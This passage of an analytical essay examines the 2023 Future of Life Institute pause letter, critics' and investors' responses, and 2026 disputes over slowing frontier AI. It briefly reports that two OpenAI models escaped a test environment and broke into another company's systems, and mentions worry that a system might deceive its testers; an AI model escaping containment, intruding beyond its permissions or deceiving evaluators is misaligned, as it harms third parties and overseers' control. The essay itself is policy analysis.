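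thezvi thought that training was a much better place to intervene. To train a large model, a developer needs a lot of money, time, expertise and specialised equipment, and few organisations have them. Almost anyone can build on a model that already exists. He saw little hope of controlling what people would build on GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, Meta's model, which was already circulating outside the company's control. An agency can recall a car, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

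The think tanks are right about harms such as biased lending, where a rule against the harm is easier to write and enforce than a limit on training, and leaves useful systems alone. But if a single user could do enormous damage with a copied model, the case for limiting training is stronger, because a rule on uses would apply to too many people and take effect too late.

Three years later, Washington still had not settled whether to regulate the uses of AI or the models themselves. In the Reason article *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, Nicastro (2026) found that Republican bills in Congress tended to focus more on the development and deployment of models than on how individuals used AI, the reverse of what Strain had recommended.

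### What the critics thought the letter asked for

Several of these writers described a broader proposal than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had made. The R Street Institute essay described the signatories as "calling to freeze deployment and research on artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for six months". Thierer repeated "deployment and research" on his blog but limited it to "giant" AI technologies. The letter covered only the largest training runs, and FLI had confirmed in its FAQ about a week before the essay that people could keep using systems already on the market.

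In Project Syndicate, Strain quoted the letter as calling on laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems" but left out the next four words, "more powerful than GPT-4". Bloomberg Opinion described the letter as a call for a pause in AI research. Bailey quoted the request correctly but then attacked a moratorium by American and European governments, "as called for in the open letter". FLI had named no governments and wanted governments to act only if a voluntary pause failed. Castro complained that the letter compared language models to human cloning and eugenics, but a footnote in the letter lists those as examples of technologies that societies had restrained.

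These mistakes matter because the argument from trial and error depends on what the pause would have stopped. A freeze on all deployment and research would have ended most learning by use. Under the actual proposal, millions of people would have kept using GPT-4 and finding its faults, and developers would have kept fixing them, as the Future of Life Institute wanted. Anything people could learn only from a stronger model would have come about six months later.

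### The burden of proof

The critics had a stronger case against the letter's standard for powerful systems, which had no end date. Bloomberg Opinion called the demand for confidence that effects would be positive and risks manageable "a formula for outright stagnation". The editors read it as ruling out any bad effects, which FLI had not written.

On a more generous reading, developers would have to show that the good effects outweigh the bad. thezvi supported the letter but found even this standard completely unreasonable. He called it a real point against the letter and argued that no new technology with wide effects on society could meet it. A drug company can run a trial because it knows roughly who will take the drug and for what illness, but the effects of a general-purpose model depend on what millions of people later decide to do with it, which no test before training can reveal.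 He also thought that people who believe a new model might kill everyone should argue that openly instead of demanding proof that it won't take jobs.

thezvi preferred a narrower test, about containment and existential risk. This is a large improvement because it removes the need to forecast effects on jobs or public debate. He also wanted developers to publish risk assessments before releasing a system. But his wording requires them to be "certain" that the system passes, whereas FLI had asked only for confidence. He doubted that a model like GPT-5 would be dangerous but said the risk was not zero, so his rule, read strictly, would have blocked it.

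So the defenders had no workable standard either, at least in the first weeks. But the critics' default, permissionless innovation, isn't right for every technology. It requires people who want a restriction to show harm first. That suits office software, whose faults are annoying but can be fixed, but hardly anyone would apply it to a nuclear reactor, whose builder has to show in advance that it is safe. FLI tried to cover the whole range by asking for more confidence as the possible effects grew. Bailey and the Bloomberg editors left out this requirement when they quoted the sentence before it. The two sides disagreed about where a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 belonged on that range, and in March 2023 nobody had such a model to test.

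### The record after GPT-4

In spring 2026 Koopman and Frazier, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, argued against the new proposal to halt data centres by pointing to what had happened since the 2023 letter. Six six-month periods had passed without a pause, they wrote, and developers had gone from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, yet "Nothing fundamentally broke." They said AI systems had proved testable and remained under the control of the institutions that used them. They saw the problems that did arise as familiar human failures, "not systems escaping human control".

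The think-tank critics were right that models well beyond GPT-4 came out without the catastrophe some feared. That is strong evidence against the view that disaster would follow as soon as developers passed that level. If each half-year had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the probability of getting through six without one would have been below 2%. The record is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. At a 10% chance per half-year, which most people would find intolerable, six half-years without a catastrophe would still have been slightly more likely than not (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53). This calculation also assumes a constant risk, but many signatories expected the risk to grow as the systems became more powerful.

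FLI also had not predicted that anything would happen by a particular date. It wrote that such systems "can pose profound risks" and phrased its worst fears as questions. Koopman and Frazier also claimed that no one had proposed a feasible system of governance since the letter. FLI had published policy recommendations within weeks of the letter, so the claim is true only if those recommendations were not feasible.

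The letter had asked about automating every job, but by 2026 AI had not dramatically changed employment. That July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed *We Must Act Now*, a short statement warning that AI might transform the economy over the next ten years and calling for new guardrails and institutions (beSpacific, 2026). Mani Basharzad of the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian institute, repeated the 2023 argument in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026). He wanted governments to wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm and make no rules about what might happen. He quoted the economist John Cochrane, who saw AI everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". This is a fair reply to claims of mass unemployment in 2026, but it does not test a warning about the following decade. Basharzad also noted that Tyler Cowen had signed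 the statement. Cowen could do so without changing his mind about the pause, because the statement did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

That same month, two OpenAI models got out of their research environment during a test and broke into another AI company's internal systems, according to 444.hu's *Kutatók kérik, hogy lassítsák a mesterséges intelligencia fejlesztését, mielőtt baj lesz* (2026), a Hungarian news report. These events were harder to reconcile with the claim that AI systems had stayed under control.

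Free-market critics can reply that humanity survived this error and can learn from it, as their theory predicts. But the models escaped human control in a small way, only months after Koopman and Frazier wrote that nothing of the kind had happened. The break-in occurred during a test, so a policy that regulated how customers use AI and left development alone would have missed it. Laws against computer intrusion may well apply, but only after the damage has been done.

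Some of the people with the most practical experience of these systems were not reassured by that experience. 444.hu reported that in 2026, 1,171 researchers and managers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed an open letter asking the American government to join international efforts to manage the pace of AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could understand or control. Nobody from OpenAI had signed FLI's letter in 2023. The 2026 signatories may also be wrong about the future, but they had used the technology they were judging.

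The free-market case changed little in response. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (14 September 2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still argued that there were better ways to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". By that year, the risks included events that critics in 2023 could only have called hypothetical.

Andrew McAfee, who writes the newsletter The Geek Way, refused to sign the economists' statement because he thought it asked people to build institutions before they knew what AI would do. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he recalled the proposed pause as a possible example of a bad intervention and wondered how many of the original signatories still thought it would have been a good idea. CBS News reported that Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had been quietly founding his own AI company at the time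 of the pause letter. Steve Wozniak, another well-known signatory, supported a stricter call in October 2025 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (O'Brien 2025).

McAfee wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the ability to respond quickly to whatever AI brings. Some of his readers doubted that they could. One replied that this assumes institutions can still catch up with a system "moving faster than they can understand or legislate". Another pointed out that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade. The free-market critics don't trust Congress to write good rules in advance, but if it is as slow and clumsy as they say, they also have little reason to expect it to correct errors in time.

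## How technology investors and founders answered, on both sides

Investors and founders made many of the same points as the economists and think tanks, often in a single tweet. But many had money at stake, and each side soon accused the other of arguing for its own profit.

### The first objections

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, opposed the pause on Twitter on 31 March 2023. He wrote that there were no "experts" to settle the matter, that so many parties would never agree, and that committees and bureaucracy would solve nothing (24/7 Wall St., 2023). He accepted that AI had dangers but thought the good outweighed the bad, and he trusted a marketplace of ideas more than central planning.

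Armstrong's objection resembles Cowen's and has the same gap, since people who cannot judge AI's risks cannot know that its benefits are larger. The proposed pause would have allowed experiments like the one his company, Coinbase, had just run, a small example of the decentralised learning he preferred. Coinbase compared ChatGPT's reviews of crypto tokens with its own manual ones. The results matched in more than half the cases, but ChatGPT missed some high-risk assets, so the company did not yet use it for reviews.

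Bill Ackman, founder of the hedge fund Pershing Square, was more worried about America's enemies. He tweeted that a six-month shutdown would give "the bad guys" six more months to catch up, and that delaying the Manhattan Project and letting the Nazis catch up would have been a mistake, according to Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. He did not name the letter, and Business Insider wrote only that he was "apparently" responding to it, but his mention of a six-month shutdown leaves little doubt. By comparing AI to the atomic bomb, Ackman also conceded more danger than Armstrong had.

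On 5 April Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates doubted the plan too. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit the company to a pause. In June Fortune (2023) quoted Pichai's remark that the issue was "sort of a collective action problem". In such a problem, every firm might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each loses by slowing down alone, which is why FLI had asked for a coordinated pause.

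### Andreessen's essay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) made the investors' case at far greater length, in about 7,000 words. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, published the essay on its website on 6 June. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

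Andreessen began with the benefits. Human intelligence improves almost everything people do, he argued, and AI will add to it, so developing AI is a moral obligation. He then took up five fears:

- AI will kill everyone. He called this a category error. Evolution made animals fight to survive, but AI is code that people own and control, and it will no more decide to kill them than a toaster will.
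- AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation. He feared the remedy more, because he expected controls on what AI may say to keep growing, as he believed controls on social media had.
- AI will take all the jobs. This assumes a fixed amount of work to share out. In his account, machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers.
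- AI will make inequality much worse. He replied that the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone.
- AI will help bad people do bad things. He agreed with this one, but thought that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI were the right response.

Andreessen's answer on extinction is the weakest. A chess program has no desires, yet it will take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. The signatories who feared extinction worried that people would lose control of a capable system, and Andreessen assumed that people would keep control. His answer on jobs is better if machines do only part of the work. But he also applied it to a world in which machines do all of it, where new industries would create jobs only if people could still do something better or more cheaply than the machines.

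The critic Alan Jacobs pointed out another inconsistency in notes he added to a copy of the essay. Andreessen calls AI "infinitely patient" and "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits, but treats it as only mathematics and code when he discusses its risks. Andreessen could reply that he meant how AI would behave, not what it would feel, but the risks also depend on how it would behave.

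### How much of the essay answers the letter

Andreessen never named the letter, but he linked to a New York Times article about Musk and the risks of AI published on 29 March, the day the letter reached the press. His answers on misinformation, jobs and extinction correspond to the letter's opening questions. He did not discuss a six-month pause, a limit at GPT-4's level or shared safety protocols. He described his opponents' demands as ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres. FLI had not asked for a ban or airstrikes; the idea of airstrikes came from Yudkowsky's article in TIME.

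He argued that nobody can stop AI because anyone can learn to build it from free online courses, so a ban would require a world government that monitored every computer. This is a strong objection to banning AI altogether, but a poor one to pausing the largest training runs, which only a handful of organisations could have carried out.

Andreessen also asked what evidence would prove the pessimists wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was getting into a danger zone. This question does apply to the letter, and FLI had not answered it, though the signatories could fairly say that the six months were for working out such tests. Andreessen's own claims, such as that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will", were no easier to refute.

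He ended by proposing that large companies, startups and open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to use and alter) all build AI as fast as they can, and that the government protect none of them from competition. He also wanted government and business to use AI together against crime, disease and climate change, and the West to beat China to global dominance in the technology.

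In October Andreessen published a broader "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" praising technology and markets. Only part of it is about AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted his claim that AI can save lives "if we let it".

### Baptists and bootleggers

The most influential part of Andreessen's June essay is about who gains from regulation. He wrote that two groups wanted Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers wanted to sell illegal liquor without competition from legal sellers. In AI, his Baptists are the people who truly fear disaster, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals.

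Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he said the big banks took over the process and later grew much larger. In a July podcast, he likewise accused "big companies" of wanting "a government-protected cartel", with so many compliance rules that every AI firm would need fleets of lawyers. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that his firm would not name the companies.

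If the pause had been a bootlegger's scheme, the leading laboratories should have supported it, but they did not. Altman did not sign, Pichai would not commit, and Anthropic told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. OpenAI told Wired for *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that it was not training GPT-5 at the time, so signing might even have required little of it. The pause would also have let rivals catch up, which a cartel would not want.

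The argument fits the permanent part of FLI's programme much better. Auditors, certification and a dedicated regulator cost money, which a large company can afford more easily than a startup. In May 2023 Altman and other technology executives testified before Congress, and many of them went on to call for regulation. At the end of that month Altman also signed a short statement on the risk of extinction (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*), but it did not call for a pause.

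Altman endorsed the warning and the rules but not the halt. A bootlegger would do that, but so would someone who sincerely thought AI dangerous and did not want to stop while competitors carried on. Andreessen's theory gives no way to distinguish the two, and he made it harder to test by adding that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Jacobs followed one of the links under that passage and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as dangers.

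The theory is more useful as advice on writing rules. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, publish drafts and keep the largest firms from choosing their own auditors. A limit only on training runs larger than GPT-4's would have exempted nearly every startup.

### The investors who signed

Some investors and founders supported the letter even though they had money in AI. Jaan Tallinn, who signed because he was worried about extinction, had led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and might have lost a lot of money in a long halt. Connor Leahy, who ran a small AI lab called Conjecture, also signed. Emad Mostaque told Wired that it was time "to put commercial priorities to the side", though his image-generation company would have lost little from a limit on models more powerful than GPT-4.

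Musk had a more obvious conflict of interest. He registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it in July. People who already suspected him of wanting to slow a competitor could now make the more specific charge that he wanted time to catch up. The timing fits that charge, because a new company with no model had nothing to pause and could have hired staff, bought chips and trained systems up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI waited.

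Musk said, as Fortune reported in June, that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause. If so, he wasn't relying on it to help his company. But he said this after everyone had declined to pause, and he could have hoped for an advantage without expecting one. He had also been quarrelling with OpenAI about politics. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’*, he had tweeted that training AI to be "woke" was deadly.

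Musk may well have feared AI, disliked OpenAI's version of it and wanted a share of the market. Whatever his motives, he was asking competitors to pause while he quietly founded a company to compete with them, and he should have told the public. This is a good reason to discount his signature, but not Tallinn's or Bengio's.

### What a motive can show

The same suspicion applied to the letter's opponents. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that early investors like Andreessen stood to gain among the most from the technology he promoted. He also sat on the board of Meta, the maker of Llama, so a rule that exempted open-source AI would have suited him as both an investor and a board member. Gates had co-founded Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI. Armstrong's company only used AI, so he had less to gain.

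Someone's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Readers can test Andreessen's argument about jobs against economic theory and employment figures without knowing what he owns. Andreessen accepted this in principle, writing that it "isn't sufficient" to attack people's motives and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits, but a few paragraphs later he compared many of those people to a cult.

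Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. If the head of a laboratory says an unreleased model is safe or frightening, few people can check, so it is sensible to ask what he gains by being believed. Motives also help predict what people will do once they have influence over a regulator. Someone who argues against his own financial interest, as Tallinn did, is probably sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

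### Sacks, Musk and the 2026 argument over pacing

In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories asked for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", with outside evaluators and coordination between companies. Altman agreed, as did Musk, whose laboratory is now called SpaceXAI. Musk had been a vocal critic of Anthropic, but he wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei said the models of 2023 had not been powerful enough to act coherently in the world or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

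The next day on X, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, answered the call for a slower pace with "go ahead". He chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. If they refused to act without their preferred regulations, he said, the public would know that they were after regulatory capture or trying to influence an election.

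Sacks also thought they had selfish reasons to slow down. A company whose model enabled a destructive cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages, and customers prefer reliable products. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for predictability.

He was right that a company can slow down by itself, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training for about two weeks that summer. Altman also wrote on 13 September that the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. But in the same post that mocked Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, Sacks told the two firms that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Amodei had asked for the waiver because an agreement between two dominant competitors to hold back a product can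 break antitrust law.

On 14 September he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead the company. He also said that China would race ahead if America paused all development, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported. The statements are compatible if he meant that a few firms could safely slow down but the whole country could not stop. He did not say how much of a slowdown would be too much.

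Writers outside the free-market camp were also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and took this as a reason for government to regulate the industry instead of letting it police itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a costly race to build the largest models might not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the proposal might be sincere but thought that extra time would also help the leading laboratories strategically.

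Critics suspected Musk in 2023 of wanting a slowdown because his company was behind, and later suspected Amodei of wanting one because his was ahead. People can easily find a motive in either position. A slowdown might protect a leader or help a follower, depending on who has to obey it and for how long, so its terms are better evidence of motive than the proposer's position.

By late October there was some evidence of that kind. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. In *AI #191*, thezvi described it as a weaker version of something like the FRONTIER Act, another proposal, and found the episode troubling. A company that offers Congress its own draft is doing what Andreessen accused the banks of doing. But the bootleggers Andreessen described want rules too strict for their rivals to meet, and a weaker bill looks more like a company's ordinary attempt to lighten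 its own obligations.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons resembled Andreessen's and Ackman's, and included the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He still wanted a slower pace, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

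## What signatories and defenders said the pause was for

Almost none of the early signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec for *Why They're Worried* (2023) had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. The sample is small, and people who answer such an email probably care more than those who ignore it. But they answered within about two months of the letter, so their accounts are less affected by hindsight than later ones.

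Supporters hoped for time to write safety rules, practice at cooperation between the laboratories, common knowledge that many experts were worried, and attention from politicians and the public. The first two required the laboratories to stop training, but the letter could achieve the last two even if the laboratories ignored it.

### Time to write safety rules

At a press conference after the letter came out, Yoshua Bengio said that society was not ready for the harmful uses of powerful AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a report by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. He wanted better guardrails, ways to audit large models, and international talks like those on nuclear weapons. He warned that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere".

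Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wanted people to get some experience of how existing models could be used and misused before developers raced to build the next one. He worried that firms were moving on before anyone had learned much. The think-tank critics also valued learning by use, but saw it as a reason to keep building.

Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. He thought they might have only one chance to get something right with AI. Sam Altman had described the same danger, but he proposed releasing weaker systems early.

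Stuart Russell addressed his argument to people who want the AI industry to grow. He said the Chernobyl disaster had "decimated the global nuclear industry" as well as destroying lives, and he did not want the same to happen to his own field. A pro-progress reader can accept this reason for caution, because a bad accident might delay the benefits of AI by far more than six months. But the argument supports a pause only if people would have used the time to make such an accident less likely.

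### Practice at cooperation

Max Tegmark blamed the AI race more on competition than on the people in it. In an interview a month after he signed, he used the name Moloch, a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", for the pressures that push people toward outcomes none of them chose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in its FAQ that it believed the laboratories would like a pause but might feel unable to stop while rivals carried on. It said a public commitment by all of them would ease that pressure. FLI's "central hope" was that the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

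thezvi, who valued the pause mainly as practice, compared it to ARC's test of GPT-4, which he saw as a dress rehearsal for tests that would matter later. He wanted the laboratories to agree to stop, use the time to work out some shared safety rules, and then build on that success to get better regulation. In his view, the biggest barrier to cooperation is often that nobody believes the others will cooperate.

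A successful pause would have given people a reason to believe it, but a public request that every laboratory ignores may give them a reason to doubt it. Thezvi himself thought the pause was unlikely to succeed.

Some signatories hoped the letter would help developers even without an agreement. Peter Reiner, a professor who studies the ethics of brain science, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies cover for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in the way. The Future of Life Institute's own view of what happened was closer to Perilli's. It wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (30 May 2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even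 a slowdown".

### Common knowledge and public attention

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. An engineer who privately fears where her field is going may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. With a public list of respected names, she and her colleagues can all see that others share her fear. Tegmark told the Guardian in September 2023 that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of sounding like scaremongering Luddites. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who signed, said the letter "shows how many people are deeply worried".

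The list of signatories showed that many experts wanted AI to slow down, but not how many of them feared extinction. Most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn of. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

Others signed mainly to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Perilli, who had expected no pause, thought the letter was the only way to get so much press coverage and interest from regulators. Phillip Isola of MIT said that many people think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". He was optimistic about how quickly the American government was moving, though he expected it to mess things up.

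### FLI's policy paper

When Tyler Cowen complained that the letter had no concrete, workable recommendations, FLI had not yet published its fuller proposals. They came on 12 April, in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page paper for governments. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Governments should require independent auditors to test powerful general-purpose models before release. Auditors would certify a model only if its developer had taken suitable steps against the risks and disclosed those that remained.
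2. Firms should have to complete a full risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
3. Each country should set up an AI agency on a plan that the economist Anton Korinek had published in 2021. The agency would decide which systems to oversee, demand assessments of their effects and act on what it found.
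4. Developers of general-purpose systems should be strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim would not have to prove carelessness.
5. Governments should require hidden marks in models, so that developers can trace leaks like that of Meta's Llama in March 2023.
6. Governments should spend much more on safety research, and reserve for it at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory.
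7. Governments should fund standards for telling real content from synthetic, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and require AI systems to put the user's interests first.

The paper largely answers the complaint where the lasting institutions are concerned. The letter had listed them in a single sentence, whereas the paper describes their powers and points to existing models, such as the European Union's draft AI Act, in enough detail for a legislator to have started drafting. The fourth recommendation also partly matches the free-market position, because it leaves developers free to build and makes them pay for damage. But it is stricter than the ordinary law of negligence, and the think-tank writers had mostly wanted to rely on existing law.

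The paper does little to address Cowen's deeper doubt about whether governments would do any of this well. FLI cited the bans on biological weapons, the pause on human genetic engineering and the approval of new drugs as successes that had made humankind much safer. It did not mention the patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved, which a free-market reader would raise first.

FLI still gave no limit in computing power for the pause, although it reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computation as the next largest model. Even a rough limit near GPT-4's level would therefore have left every other known model well below it.

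The Future of Life Institute's paper made it less clear when training could resume. The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but the institute now described one with no end date, lasting until there were "protocols in place" to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Yet the certificates it proposed would let a developer release a model with "residual risks deemed tolerable", so a model could earn a certificate and still fail the test for ending the pause.

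FLI wrote that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments worked through its seven recommendations, but the recommendations applied whether or not the laboratories stopped. Someone could therefore support all seven and still oppose the pause.

### A compromise that few fully believed

thezvi, who had complained that the letter mixed propaganda and lost jobs with loss of control, was confident that FLI had done this on purpose, because a pause in training was the only step readily available that could prepare people to deal with either kind of danger. But a pause would have left GPT-4 on the market, where people could already use it to write propaganda or do someone's job. It was a much better fit for the fear of losing control of future systems.

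The letter's mix of near-term and long-term risks also won over few of the people who cared most about present harms. Emily Bender attacked FLI for its longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Arvind Narayanan thought the letter ignored the form of each problem that was already hurting people, and that containment would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve. thezvi compared the mention of near-term risks to a peace offering that hardly anyone accepted.

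A narrower letter would probably have drawn fewer signatures. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read all of it. They signed because they wanted AI to slow down and thought it important to say so in public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, and said this was fine.

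People who mainly feared extinction complained that the letter asked for too little. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed it as a step in the right direction but preferred Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Jaan Tallinn also signed because he feared extinction. Connor Leahy did not agree with everything in the letter but called it a good reality check.

This breadth became a problem when someone tried to defend the exact proposal. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community includes many people worried about AI, organised an online debate about pausing. In his announcement, *Debate series*, he wrote that the letter had drawn "substantial attention" to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. He based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's debate journal.

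Scott Alexander summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for simply asking companies to stop for six months. Alexander called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". People had signed it to support one or another of the positions it combined.

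He gave two main reasons. First, most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare to train their next big model anyway, so the pause might not have delayed anything. Second, the world would be roughly where it had started when the pause ended, except that there might be a compute overhang and the most careful developers might have lost part of their lead.

The participants preferred other plans. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had an agency able to check new models. Some wanted a total stop, which might delay AI by a few decades, and others wanted no pause.

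These plans show that the signatories' aims called for pauses of different timing and length. Someone who wants time for safety research has reason to delay the pause until there are better models to study. Someone who wants regulators in place should end the pause when they exist, rather than on a set date. A short, early pause is best suited to practicing cooperation, because the companies have little to lose and failure would do little harm. thezvi supported the pause for that reason, but FLI had also promised safety rules and governance, which needed much longer.

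Alexander's "nobody" is a slight overstatement. thezvi wrote that he would be thrilled if the pause happened, and some of those who answered Struckman and Kupiec wanted it too. One of them struggled to think of a moment in history when a six-month cool-down would not have improved how people adopted a technology. The debaters also came from a community that thinks mostly about extinction, so a signatory worried about misinformation might have defended the letter differently.

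David Manheim, who took part, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents had objected to something supporters were not suggesting, much as the think-tank critics had objected to a freeze on all AI research.

### Supporters who distrusted regulation

thezvi noticed that some "very libertarian-leaning people" were suddenly asking for regulation and audits, and he thought this deserved more attention than it got. He did not name them, but he shared much of their distrust. He called the standard objections to regulators "usually highly accurate" and expected any new AI agency to stifle innovation. He also thought that if the next systems might kill everyone, this could be exactly what people needed.

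Alexander set out the argument at more length in *Pause For Thought*, as an answer to the many people in technology who are libertarians and sceptical of regulation. He wrote that regulation fails in a predictable way, usually stopping bad things but stopping good things too. In his examples, the American drug regulator makes approval so expensive that hundreds of thousands of people die from the delays, but the drugs it approves are mostly safe. San Francisco's housing regulators approve almost nothing, so the city has a terrible shortage of homes but few bad new ones. If AI regulators behaved in the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop, but the systems they approved would be safe. Alexander found this prospect depressing if the worst AI could do was produce more spam, but someone who feared the end of the world might accept it.

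The argument works because it assumes most of what Cowen said about government is true. Someone who expects the same slow, obstructive agency as Cowen but fears AI more can support a pause. So they disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, which public choice theory cannot settle.

But regulators also fail in ways other than being too strict. Andreessen complained that they protect large firms, which doesn't make anyone safer. Alexander's nuclear example is also weak. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created its nuclear regulator in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, though with little or no measurable harm to health. He also shared thezvi's worry that a dangerous system might deceive its testers, in which case even a strict regulator might approve it.

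Alexander did not want a permanent ban on AI because he thought a future without it was riskier. By then he put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, down from the 33% he had given in his reply to Cowen. He put the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, with engineered diseases as the most likely cause. But he thought short, carefully designed pauses could reduce the risk from AI a lot without adding much to the other dangers.

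### Tegmark's later accounts

Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster in the six months after the letter. Tegmark told the Guardian on 21 September 2023 that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working toward models more powerful than GPT-4, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". He still considered the letter a success because it had helped make the dangers of AI a mainstream subject, according to The Decoder's report on the interview, *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*.

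Tegmark, like Musk, said he had not expected a pause, but both said so only after the laboratories had declined to pause. A coordinated pause had been FLI's central hope in March. But FLI had also written that month that the letter could help build political will, so Tegmark did not invent this wider aim afterwards to excuse a failure.

Tegmark still wanted a pause, with developers making no more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards. He expected that agreeing on standards would "naturally cause the pause", and he no longer spoke of six months. Cowen could fairly have cited this as a sign that some supporters wanted more than a temporary halt. In another Guardian interview, which Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'* reposted, Tegmark argued that standards would turn the contest into a "race to the top".

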